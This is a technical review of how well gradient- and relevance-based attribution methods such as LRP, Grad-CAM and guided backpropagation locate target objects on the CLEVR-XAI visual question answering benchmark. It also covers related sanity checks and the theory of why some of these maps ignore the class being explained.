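Larger targets also raise the score of a map that doesn't favor any object. The other objects in a scene cover about 2,200 pixels on average, so a map spread evenly over all objects would score about 0.31 for a target of 1,000 pixels. Grad-CAM's 0.29 is no better than that. The study has no all-objects scores for the large targets alone, so we can't tell how much of the gradient's improvement comes from better selection.

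### Settings chosen on the test masks

Arras and colleagues chose the settings and pooling for each method by its score on the Single Object masks, then reported scores on the same questions and masks. For SmoothGrad they could choose from 800 combinations (five noise levels, four numbers of noisy copies, four versions of the gradient and ten poolings). For Grad-CAM they had three, because they varied only the exact point in the last convolutional layer where they computed the map.

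With 39,000 questions, luck is unlikely to have decided which settings won. The problem is that someone with an ordinary photograph has no mask to tune on and may well choose worse settings. The cost can be large:

| Method | Best setting | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Average-colour baseline | Black baseline | Mass falls from 0.71 to 0.27, rank from 0.53 to 0.27 |
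| SmoothGrad and VarGrad | 300 copies, noise level 0.05 | At most 100 copies, noise of at least 0.10 | Mass falls by at least 0.10, rank by at least 0.08 |
| Guided backpropagation | Modified rule at every ReLU | Only in the convolutional layers | Accuracy falls by about 0.10 |
| Deconvnet | Modified rule only in the convolutional layers | At every ReLU | Accuracy falls to near zero |
| LRP | Positive-only rule in all hidden layers | Epsilon rule in every layer | Very poor results |

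The alternative settings are reasonable. The original integrated gradients paper used a black baseline, and the SmoothGrad paper recommends about 50 copies and noise between 0.10 and 0.20. Guided backpropagation and Deconvnet differ by only one condition at the ReLU, yet they need opposite settings. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that users normally have no such measure to tune with, and say that an ideal method would have no free parameters. The scores are best read as what each method can achieve on this one network when someone tunes it knowing where the targets are.

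The study also has a possible conflict of interest. In BIFOLD's *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news item from a Berlin research institute, Wojciech Samek, one of the study's three researchers, says that LRP came out of a project with Klaus-Robert Müller and welcomes its good result. But LRP's lead doesn't depend on careful tuning. Excitation backprop, which uses a single rule throughout and has nothing to tune except the pooling, still scores 0.80, well above the 0.71 of the best method outside the LRP family. The choice of the positive-only rule over the epsilon rule does matter.

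Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, repeated part of the experiment, again with a Relation Network. They also merged the network's batch normalisation into neighbouring layers, which leaves its outputs unchanged. With squared pooling, LRP on the modified network had a mass accuracy of 0.83 and a rank accuracy of 0.70, close to the original 0.85 and 0.72. Excitation backprop scored lower than before, at 0.70 and 0.61.

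They also scored the same LRP maps using the largest channel value instead of the squares. Mass accuracy dropped from 0.83 to 0.46, so squaring the scores accounts for nearly half of LRP's mass accuracy. Rank accuracy was 0.71 with the largest channel value.

### The clash with randomisation tests

The good scores for guided backpropagation contradict a well-known argument against it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map should change if the network loses what it has learned. They tested this in two ways:

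1. In the model test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared each new map with the original.
2. In the data test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed a great deal when these tests randomized the network's layers, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues compare the two guided methods to an edge detector, which draws a convincing outline of a bird without using a network. They conclude that such methods can't help anyone debug a model.

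Arras and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM ahead of the gradient and far ahead of Grad-CAM. They object that the randomisation tests measure how a map changes when the network changes, which is very different from whether the map correctly explains one prediction of the network in use. Their own evaluation changes neither the network nor the images.

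Grad-CAM can pass the randomisation tests and still miss the target, because a map that changes when the weights change can still be wrong. Guided backpropagation's result is harder to reconcile with those tests. On average, it places 0.58 of its attribution on the target. Every scene has at least three objects, so if its maps did not depend on the question, that average could hardly exceed a third. In this network, its maps must therefore depend on the question and on what the upper layers have learned about matching questions to objects.

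That doesn't prove Adebayo and colleagues wrong about image classifiers. The question can lead a Relation Network to process the objects differently before the final layers, and a classifier has no comparable input. Guided backpropagation's almost identical maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat", described earlier, fit their result. Their concern about debugging also remains, because high scores on correct answers alone can't rule out a method that ignores the network. A program that read the question and looked up the sphere in the scene graph would get a perfect score on CLEVR-XAI without using the network. The maps for the wrongly answered question about the yellow ball are better evidence on this point, because all of them, including guided backpropagation's, moved to the brown cylinder.

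Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trace part of the disagreement to the images. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to the digit, and their maps will then look alike even if the method is sound. They therefore built tasks with several objects. In one, they sometimes added a rectangle or a circle to the picture of a digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify what they had added. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps highlighted the object each network needed and differed visibly from the maps of a random network.

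Yona and Greenfeld then placed pairs of small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the photograph from the first group of classes determined the label. Both methods marked both photographs before the network was trained on this task, and only the espresso afterwards. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps but give no localisation scores, and the network classified only about 77% of the pairs correctly. Still, the experiment shows that guided backpropagation can pass a randomisation test when the image contains a distractor. Since both methods pass, they conclude that these tests may be too weak to choose between methods.

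In their repeat of the CLEVR-XAI experiment, Pahde and colleagues compared the map for the network's answer with the map for another answer chosen at random. For LRP and Excitation backprop, the similarity was between 0.98 and 1.00. So although a new question moves the map to a new object, explaining "rubber" instead of "metal" for the same question leaves it almost unchanged. These maps seem to show which object the network used, but very little about why it gave one answer rather than another. Pahde and colleagues warn against treating this similarity as a fault in itself, because maps that concentrate on the right object will resemble one another.

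### Removing pixels and retraining

The CLEVR-XAI results also conflict with those of the remove-and-retrain test by Hooker and colleagues. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the test replaces the highest-scoring pixels of every training image with an average colour, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls compared with removing random pixels, the better the method. By this test, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random. On CLEVR-XAI, however, integrated gradients puts 71% of its squared scores on a target that covers less than 3% of the image, far more than random scores would.

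If one removes pixels from an image and runs the original network on it, the output may fall simply because the network was not trained on damaged images. Retraining the network on damaged images makes a fall in its accuracy better evidence that the removed pixels held useful information.

The main objection of Arras and colleagues is that the map explained the original network, not the new one. Suppose the original network recognises metal from a bright reflection on the sphere, and a map correctly marks that reflection. With the reflection removed, a new network can learn to recognise metal from the rest of the surface. Accuracy then barely falls, so the correct map looks no better than a random one. The test is therefore much better at showing whether a map covers all the useful evidence in an image than at showing which object a particular network used. Some of the difference may also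 come from the task, since Hooker and colleagues worked with image classifiers.

### Later uses of the benchmark

Later studies have reused the scenes or measures more often than they have repeated the full comparison. The *CLEVR-XAI* documentation links to code for scoring maps, but lists the code for generating them on the Relation Network as still to be released. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) uses rank accuracy and a version of mass accuracy restricted to pixels with positive scores, but does not use the questions.

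Katakam replaced the questions with the task of classifying the dominant material, then measured how much attribution fell on all objects. The classifier, a ResNet-18 using 64 by 64 pixel images, reached only about 58% accuracy. The masks covered 16.2% of the picture. Integrated gradients put 0.151 of its attribution on objects, the gradient 0.162 and SmoothGrad 0.169, compared with 0.154 for a random map. In the original experiment, integrated gradients got 0.97 on the same kind of mask.

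The two figures for integrated gradients can't be compared, because Katakam used a black baseline, a different network and a task without a target object. Deleting pixels in order of their score gave the same result, 0.479, for integrated gradients, the gradient and the random map. Integrated gradients had its highest point on an object in 29% of images, against 16% for the random map, so its maps contained some information. But differences of one or two hundredths in mass accuracy are too small to support a ranking.

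In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) made their own CLEVR scenes with a red or blue cube or ball, and added up to three yellow cylinders as distractors. One classifier named the shape and another the colour. In the two examples they print, Grad-CAM-style maps fall on the target and avoid the cylinder. This looks much better than Grad-CAM's 0.09 on CLEVR-XAI, but they report no localisation score, and the task is easier because no question determines the target. A yellow cylinder is never the right object, so the classifier doesn't have to choose between possible targets.

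The evidence for the ranking on simple questions therefore still comes mainly from one small convolutional network. Extending the ranking to current architectures is not straightforward, particularly for LRP, its leading method. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on transformers and convolutional networks, leaves out standard LRP because the usual software does not support parts of modern transformers. It includes a version of LRP designed for attention layers for only one of its transformers, because that version has no rules for the attention mechanisms in the others.

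## Why do some methods mark the wrong object?

Grad-CAM's map depends on the output being explained, but it can fail to show where the evidence is in the image. Deconvnet, guided backpropagation and LRP's positive-only rule show the location better, but their maps can be almost the same for every output.

### How Grad-CAM loses the position

Imagine a layer with four cells and a feature map that responds equally to two identical spheres, one in cell 1 and one in cell 2. Only the first sphere affects the output, so the gradient is zero everywhere else:

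| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average gradient | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM (activation × average) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell-by-cell product | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient distinguishes the spheres, but Grad-CAM averages it over the cells before multiplying, so both spheres get 0.2. Multiplying cell by cell instead gives them 0.8 and 0. This is why Grad-CAM marked both copies of a repeated class in the grids that Rao and colleagues built.

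Averaging can also remove evidence altogether. If the second sphere counted against the output, with a gradient of −0.8, the average would be zero and the feature map would drop out of the explanation, even though both spheres affected the output. Cancellation like this may explain some of the blank Grad-CAM maps in the CLEVR-XAI study.

Arras and colleagues call a third effect dilution. Their network's last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 cells. Suppose feature map A responds only to the sphere, in one cell, and has a gradient of 0.8 there and zero elsewhere. Feature map B responds to the floor in 40 other cells and has a gradient of 0.02 in all 49. If every response equals 1, multiplying gradient by response in each cell gives totals of 0.8 for the sphere and 0.8 for the floor. Grad-CAM instead weights each map by its average gradient over all 49 cells, which is 0.8/49, or about 0.016, for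 A and 0.02 for B. The sphere then gets 0.016 and the floor still gets 0.8, so the sphere's share falls from one half to 2%.

Averaging does no harm if the gradient is the same in every cell. ResNets and many other classifiers average each feature map over its $Z$ cells and then apply a single linear layer:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} + b_c \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_{ck}}{Z}$$

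Here Grad-CAM gives the same map as gradient times input at that layer, apart from the cut-off at zero.

The Relation Network is a much worse case for Grad-CAM, because the question affects only the layers after the convolutional ones. Grad-CAM therefore gets information about the question only from the gradient, which it reduces to one number per feature map. It can give more weight to a feature map that responds to cyan, but if two objects are cyan, it can't highlight one over the other. This probably explains much of the gap between Grad-CAM's good scores on grids and its very poor ones on CLEVR-XAI. Where a coarse map is enough, Rao and colleagues suggest using gradient times input or integrated gradients at the last convolutional layer instead.

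### Maps that redraw the image

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, report an earlier finding by Mahendran and Vedaldi that guided backpropagation highlights any recognisable foreground object, whatever class is being explained. Its maps depend mainly on which ReLUs were active and which positions max-pooling selected, and the image determines both before anyone chooses a class.

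Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation and Deconvnet partly reconstruct the image. They start with a small network that has random weights. It cuts the image into overlapping patches $y_j$, applies filters $w_i$ to each patch, and adds up the results with weights $V_{ij,k}$ to get the logit of class $k$:

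$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i,j} V_{ij,k}\,\max(0,\; w_i \cdot y_j)$$

Guided backpropagation sends the following signal back to patch $j$:

$$\sum_i \max(0, V_{ij,k})\;\mathbb{1}_{w_i\cdot y_j>0}\; w_i$$

With many random filters, this sum is roughly proportional to the average of $\max(0, V)$ times the average of $\mathbb{1}_{w\cdot y_j>0}\,w$. The average of $\max(0, V)$ is the same positive number for every class. The other average points in the direction of the patch $y_j$, because the filters that respond to the patch all have a positive component along it, while their components in other directions cancel out. The result for each patch is therefore roughly a scaled copy of that patch, regardless of the class $k$.

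The plain gradient uses $V$ without the cut-off at zero. Its positive and negative weights average to zero, so only noise remains. Deconvnet keeps the cut-off but doesn't account for whether the filter responded to the patch, so it also gives noise in this small network. With max-pooling, Deconvnet reconstructs the image too, because max-pooling tends to select positions where the filter did respond.

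Small filters make the reconstruction easy. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A network with 70,000 hidden units but no local filters reproduced an image of 64 by 64 pixels less clearly than a convolutional network with 64 filters did.

The argument is weaker for trained networks. Trained filters don't respond to many patches, especially those without edges, so the map becomes a partial copy of the image. To explain why the class still has no effect, Nie and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights into two randomly chosen units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The histograms looked nearly the same, and they concluded that all units in that layer send back nearly the same picture, so the class only changes how those pictures are weighted. But two units with the same histogram can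 have their largest weights in different places.

Their experiments are more convincing. For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared the maps for two random classes, which differed much more for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or Deconvnet. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a kind of hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two hardly changed. In another test, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map whether VGG-16's fully connected layers had trained or random weights.

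A map that changes with the class isn't necessarily right, though. By the same theory, the gradient of a random network is noise, which also differs between classes. Researchers disagree about what the earlier work found for the gradient. Gu and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi for the claim that gradient maps don't depend on the class, while Nie and colleagues cite them for the claim that they do.

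*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that theories of this kind describe known behaviour but predict nothing new. It proposes that modified backward rules show which input information the network used in a decision rather than score the inputs. If so, two classes could have the same map because the network used the same information for both.

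### Why positive-only relevance converges

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a separate cause for LRP's positive-only rule, which Excitation backprop also uses. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. For a network with $n$ layers, the map for class $c$ is

$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v_c$$

where $v_c$ contains the logit of class $c$ and zeros for all other classes.

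Suppose that relevance can go only to a sphere or a cylinder, and that every layer uses the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

so that the sphere keeps 70% of its relevance at each step and passes 30% to the cylinder, while the cylinder keeps 60% and passes on 40%. One class starts with all its relevance on the sphere, and another starts with all of it on the cylinder:

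| Layers passed | First class (sphere, cylinder) | Other class (sphere, cylinder) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers, the two classes have practically the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches the form $u\gamma^T$, where $u$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. Then

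$$R \approx u\,(\gamma^T v_c)$$

and the class can change only the overall strength of the map. The pattern $u$ stays the same.

Negative entries can prevent this. If the matrix were

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

the columns would still add up to 1, but the difference between the two classes would grow by a factor of 1.6 at each layer. The epsilon rule, which keeps negative contributions, did not converge in the experiments. Variants of LRP that give negative contributions enough weight also escaped, but their maps were noisy. Among the modified backward rules tested, only DeepLIFT passed. It compares the image with a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

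They measured the effect on 200 images per network, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. In one test, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The similarity was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In another test, they replaced the relevance at the top of the network with two random vectors and tracked both down through the layers. With most of the modified rules, the two vectors ended up in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

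Gu and colleagues had also found that, on three ImageNet classifiers, LRP gave almost identical maps for the three most likely classes and for a random mixture of ten others. They attributed this to the ReLUs and pooling choices, which determine which units can receive relevance. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation. The plain gradient is evidence for their view, because it passes through the same ReLUs and pooling choices but its maps differ clearly between classes.

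In the example, convergence erases the difference between the objects because every layer moves relevance between the sphere and the cylinder. This doesn't always happen, because a convolutional filter that covers only one cell moves no relevance between places, and larger filters mix neighbouring places slowly. Sixt and colleagues tested a version of LRP that uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and rules like the positive-only one in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, changing the class could still make whole areas stronger or weaker, but it didn't change the fine detail within them. On ResNet-50, this mixture of rules did not prevent convergence across the image.

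LRP's good scores on grids are compatible with this. Rao and colleagues used the same kind of mixture. A grid test compares only the relative strength of four large areas, so a map can pass even if its fine detail is the same for every class.

In response to Sixt and colleagues, Arras and colleagues point out that LRP usually found the right object in CLEVR-XAI, and did so more reliably when the network was confident. This would be surprising if LRP's maps ignored the upper layers. They suggest that convergence may become a serious problem only in very deep networks, whereas theirs has 12 layers.

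Convergence doesn't require a very deep network. Sixt and colleagues found it nearly complete in their six-layer network, with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999. When Pahde and colleagues repeated the CLEVR-XAI experiment, explaining a different answer to the same question left the LRP map almost unchanged, which also points to convergence. The accuracy on CLEVR-XAI shows that a converged map can still mark the right object, but it doesn't show that the map depends on the answer.

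### Subtracting the map for the opposite class

If the maps for "elephant" and "zebra" share a large common part, subtracting one map from another should remove it. Zhang and colleagues built this idea into Excitation backprop. For the output unit "elephant", they imagine a dual unit, "not elephant", whose weights are the same with the opposite sign. Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ in the layer below and $w_i$ its weight. The two output units divide their relevance as follows:

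$$p_i = \frac{a_i \max(0, w_i)}{\sum_k a_k \max(0, w_k)} \qquad\qquad \bar p_i = \frac{a_i \max(0, -w_i)}{\sum_k a_k \max(0, -w_k)}$$

All layers further down are the same for both, and each step is linear in the relevance. The difference between the two maps is therefore

$$Z_1 \cdots Z_{n-1}\,p \;-\; Z_1 \cdots Z_{n-1}\,\bar p \;=\; Z_1 \cdots Z_{n-1}\,(p - \bar p)$$

The algorithm computes $p$ and $\bar p$, takes their difference at the top of the network, sends the result down in a single backward pass, and sets negative values in the final map to zero.

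Suppose three features are active. A trunk feature and a body feature each contribute $+2$ to "elephant", and a stripe feature contributes $-2$. The elephant unit gives half of its relevance to the trunk and half to the body, and the dual unit gives everything to the stripes. Further down, the trunk feature leads back to the elephant for 90% of its relevance, the body feature for 50%, and the stripe feature for 10%. The rest goes to the zebra:

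| Map | Elephant | Zebra |
|---|---|---|
| "Elephant" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| "Not elephant" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Difference | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| After the cut-off | 0.60 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues also tested what makes the subtraction work, using GoogleNet and the difficult VOC photographs from their pointing game:

| Variant | Without subtraction (%) | With subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation backprop | 60.4 | 72.3 |
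| Shares normalised only at the end | – | 58.1 |
| Shares never normalised | – | 41.6 |
| Deconvnet | 49.4 | 67.7 |
| Class activation map | 61.9 | 61.9 |

If the shares are not normalised at any layer, the method does slightly worse than pointing at the centre of the image. Subtracting the dual doesn't help the class activation map, because the map's dual is its exact negative. The subtraction only doubles the map and leaves its highest point in the same place. For the plain gradient, Zhang and colleagues use absolute values, which are the same for a unit and its dual, so the difference is zero everywhere.

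The Deconvnet result limits what we can conclude from the reconstruction argument. Subtracting one Deconvnet map from another raised accuracy by 18 points, so the maps must have contained information about the class in addition to what they had in common. If Deconvnet only redrew the image, the subtraction would have left little of use. Nie and colleagues based their argument for trained networks on VGG-16's fully connected layers, but the GoogleNet used here has none before its output layer.

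Subtraction doesn't stop the convergence that Sixt and colleagues describe. In the elephant example, subtraction works because the three features still lead to different places. If further layers had mixed the features until 57% of the relevance from each led to the elephant, the two maps would be equal and subtracting one from the other would leave nothing. Sixt and colleagues expect contrastive Excitation backprop to lose its class sensitivity again in a network with more fully connected layers.

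Gu and colleagues adapted the idea to LRP. Their contrastive LRP subtracts a second map, $R_{\text{dual}}$, and keeps what is positive:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

They make the second map either by reversing the signs of the last layer's weights, as Zhang and colleagues do, or by dividing the target's score equally among all other classes. Both maps start with the same total relevance, and LRP preserves that total, so they need no rescaling before the subtraction.

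In Gu and colleagues' examples of elephants and zebras, LRP marked both animals whichever class was being explained, while contrastive LRP marked only the animal of that class. Inside the network, LRP also gave almost identical maps for eight units of a fully connected layer when the image was a photograph of a toyshop. The contrastive maps showed that one unit responded most to a toy lion, another to a gorilla and another to a panda. When they covered the area that a unit's map marked, that unit's activation usually fell the most.

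They also measured how far the output for the correct class fell when they covered a 9-by-9 patch at the map's highest point. On VGG16, guided backpropagation produced the largest average drop, 0.448, compared with 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions and 0.371 for LRP. On AlexNet, the contrastive versions produced the largest drops, 0.209 and 0.203, compared with 0.184 for guided backpropagation and 0.162 for LRP. The test used ImageNet photographs, so a method could do well by marking the main object regardless of the class being explained.

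Dividing the penalty equally among the other classes has a drawback. With 1,000 classes, "elephant" gets only 1/999 of the penalty in a map for "zebra", even if an elephant fills half the picture. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, also construct a small network in which equal penalties cancel the relevance of the unit that matters most for the target, so that the map marks the wrong input. They propose penalising each class according to its probability. If $P_t$ is the probability of the target class, the relevance at the top of the network is

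$$R_t = P_t(1 - P_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_n = -P_t P_n \;\text{ for every other class } n$$

These values are the derivatives of the target's probability with respect to the logits. For example, a classifier might give a photograph a probability of 0.6 for "zebra", 0.3 for "elephant" and 0.1 for all other classes together. The relevance then starts at $+0.24$ for "zebra", $-0.18$ for "elephant" and $-0.06$ for the rest, so "elephant" now gets three quarters of the penalty.

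Iwana and colleagues tested whether the maps did more than find the main object. They made maps for the second most probable class in ImageNet photographs, then covered a small patch at each map's highest point. The probability of that class fell most with softmax-gradient LRP, for all five patch sizes. It rose with ordinary LRP, presumably because the patch covered the main object. This is better evidence of selectivity than a test on the correct class, although the second class can be another label for the same object, such as a similar breed of bird.

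The method did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was a minor part of the scene, like the chocolate sauce in one photograph. Its maps also explain the probability, not the logit. In a photograph of a spider in its web, the map for "spider web" leaves out almost all of the spider. This can be correct for the probability, because evidence for a kind of spider counts against "spider web", even if the spider also raises the "spider web" logit.

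### Selection by the question and selection by the output

In image classifiers, positive-only rules produce nearly the same heatmap whichever class is being explained, but on CLEVR-XAI their heatmaps mark the right object most reliably. This is probably because the question changes the activations before the backward pass begins, though none of these studies tested that directly.

The matrices in LRP contain the network's activations. In an image classifier, the activations depend only on the image $x$, so if relevance converges, there is one pattern per image. In a VQA model, they also depend on the question $q$:

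$$\text{classifier: } R \approx \lambda_c\, u(x) \qquad\qquad \text{VQA model: } R \approx \lambda_c\, u(x, q)$$

The pattern $u$ can change with the question, while the choice of answer to explain affects only the strength $\lambda_c$. So even if convergence were complete, the map could still move from the sphere to the cylinder when the question changes.

Suppose the question is about the sphere, and the Relation Network's comparisons with the sphere contribute 9 to a later unit while its comparisons with the cylinder contribute 1. The positive-only rule then sends 90% of that unit's relevance towards the sphere, whether the answer being explained is "metal" or "rubber". If the question is about the cylinder, the contributions can reverse, and most of the relevance then goes towards the cylinder. Guided backpropagation could benefit similarly, because the question affects which ReLUs are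 active in the layers that compare positions. The convolutional layers may then reproduce whatever part of the image the signal reaches.

A result from Arras and colleagues fits this account. Researchers often use the epsilon rule in the top layers of image classifiers because it makes LRP's maps more specific to the class. When Arras and colleagues used it in the Relation Network's last three layers, the maps were no better or slightly worse than with the positive-only rule throughout. If the network has already selected the object before those layers, a more class-sensitive rule there would do little to improve the maps.

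The maps for different answers could also be similar because the evidence for "metal" and the evidence against "rubber" are both on the sphere.

A direct test would vary the question and the explained output separately, using scenes in which the sphere and the cylinder are both metal and the model answers correctly for each. A researcher would first explain the logit for "metal" for both questions and measure how much of the map moves between them. They would then keep the question about the sphere and explain "rubber" instead of "metal", keeping the signs of the scores. If the map moves with the question but hardly changes with the explained answer, the selection of the object comes from the activations.

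Changing the answer still wouldn't show whether the rule marks a different object when the output concerns a different object, because both answers concern the sphere. To test that, one could train a second network on the same scenes without questions, with separate outputs for, say, the material of the cyan sphere and the material of the purple cylinder. The target objects would be the same as before, but only the choice of output would select between them. If the inference is right, the positive-only rule should be much less accurate on this network than on the one that takes a question as input, and the contrastive versions should regain part of the lost accuracy.

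## What should a map mark when the answer depends on several objects?

Each simple question in CLEVR-XAI has one target object, but a question such as "Is the sphere the same size as the cube?" has two. Changing the size of either would turn a "yes" into a "no", so a map that marks only the sphere leaves out half of the evidence.

When a question compares numbers of objects, the sign of the scores matters too. In "Are there more cubes than spheres?", each cube counts toward "yes" and each sphere counts against it, so an accurate map would give the cubes positive scores and the spheres negative ones. Most of the mass accuracies reported earlier were computed from squared scores, which lose this distinction.

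In a spatial question, the objects have different roles. For "What colour is the cube to the left of the sphere?", the answer is the cube's colour, and the sphere only identifies which cube is meant. Johnson and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes find the cube without the sphere, so whether the sphere belongs in the map can depend on the scene.

Counting questions are harder still. If the answer to "How many cyan things are there?" is "two", it depends on the two cyan objects and on there being no third. Removing a grey cube from the scene would not change the answer, but painting it cyan would change it to "three". One could defend a mask of the two cyan objects or a mask of everything in the scene.

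A map can also mark exactly the objects to be counted when the model has lost the count. *Knowing Where to Look?* (2018) describes how this happens in models that use attention to average the features of an image. Suppose $n$ motorcycles look alike, so that each has roughly the same features $h$, and each gets the attention weight $1/n$. The model then passes on

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, h = h$$

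which is the same for one motorcycle as for five. The attention map is perfect, but the later layers can't recover the number from this average.

Newer models can count to some extent, but the count doesn't stay in the image patches. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) made pairs of pictures that differ in the number of black dots. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one picture and replaced some of its internal values with those from the other. Up to about layer 15, replacing the values of all image patches reliably changed the model's count. In later layers this effect dropped sharply, and the last position of the prompt carried the count instead. An attention map from one of these later layers may therefore show little about how the model counted. Because all the patches were replaced together, the experiment doesn't show whether the count was in the patches with dots or in the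 white space between them.

### When the answer is "no"

If the answer to "Is there a cyan sphere?" is "yes", the map should mark the cyan sphere. If it is "no", there is nothing to mark. Suppose a network has a unit $z$ that detects cyan spheres and computes the logit for "no" as

$$S_{\text{no}} = 4 - 3z$$

In a scene without a cyan sphere, $z = 0$ and the logit is 4. All of it comes from the constant, so gradient times input and the epsilon rule give no score to any object. The reason for the answer is that the sphere is absent, and a map has no pixels to mark for an absent object.

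Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show that image classifiers use absences as evidence. A network may recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of another breed. To reveal this, they explain the same output on images that contain the missing feature. In the example, a scene with a cyan sphere might have $z = 1$, and the map for "no" would then give the sphere a score of $-3$. This shows what the network checks for, but on a different image from the one that needed explaining. They also warn that negative scores can be noise and don't prove on their own that the network uses an absence.

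The ground truth could instead include the missing object. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) argues that a good explanation should show both the concept that is present and the one that should be absent. None of the methods it tested fully did this. One reason it gives is that the methods tend not to send a signal back through an inactive ReLU, and a ReLU that detects something absent is inactive.

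Filtering the scene step by step, as CLEVR's programs do, doesn't produce a natural mask either. Suppose the scene has a cyan cube and a red sphere. If a program keeps the cyan objects and then looks for spheres among them, it finds none, so the rule for the Unique First-non-empty mask goes back a step and selects the cyan cube. If the program filtered by shape first, the same rule would select the red sphere. The order of the steps would decide which object counts as correct, even though the question and answer are the same.

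### Scores from the narrowest mask to the widest

Arras and colleagues left out existence questions with the answer "no" because no object in the scene matches the answer. They also left out every question that involves counting, about a third of the complex questions, to keep unreliable predictions out of the comparison. The Relation Network answered 72% to 93% of these questions correctly, depending on the kind, compared with 94% to 98% for the other kinds. Most of the remaining questions ask about an object's attributes or whether two objects share an attribute. The results therefore don't show how well any method explains a count or a "no" to an existence question.

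They kept the settings chosen on the simple questions and scored only correct answers. The table gives the mean mass accuracy on each of the four masks, which range from the objects that the program has to single out to everything in the scene. The last two rows are the estimates from average mask sizes given earlier.

| Map | Unique | Unique First-non-empty | Union | All Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
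| LRP | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Even over all objects | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Even over the image | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The maps are the same in every column, but the scores rise from left to right because a wider mask counts more of the attribution as correct. The first column also covers slightly fewer questions, since some have no Unique mask. Between the second and third columns, integrated gradients gains 0.17 and LRP gains 0.07. The Union mask adds objects that the program went through only on its way to the answer, so integrated gradients' gain comes from attribution that the narrower mask counts as misplaced. LRP leads by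 0.15 on the narrowest mask, but integrated gradients overtakes it on the widest.

Rank accuracy doesn't have to rise in this way, because a larger mask also requires more high-scoring pixels. LRP's score rises from 0.64 to 0.78 across the four masks, but SmoothGrad's rises only from 0.33 to 0.35.

Arras and colleagues note that the scores of LRP and integrated gradients fall by less than 0.08 from simple questions, scored on a single target object, to complex questions, scored on the Unique mask. The real loss in selectivity is probably larger than this drop suggests, because the Unique mask contains two objects on average. A map spread evenly over all objects therefore scores 0.32 on the Unique mask, compared with 0.16 on a single target.

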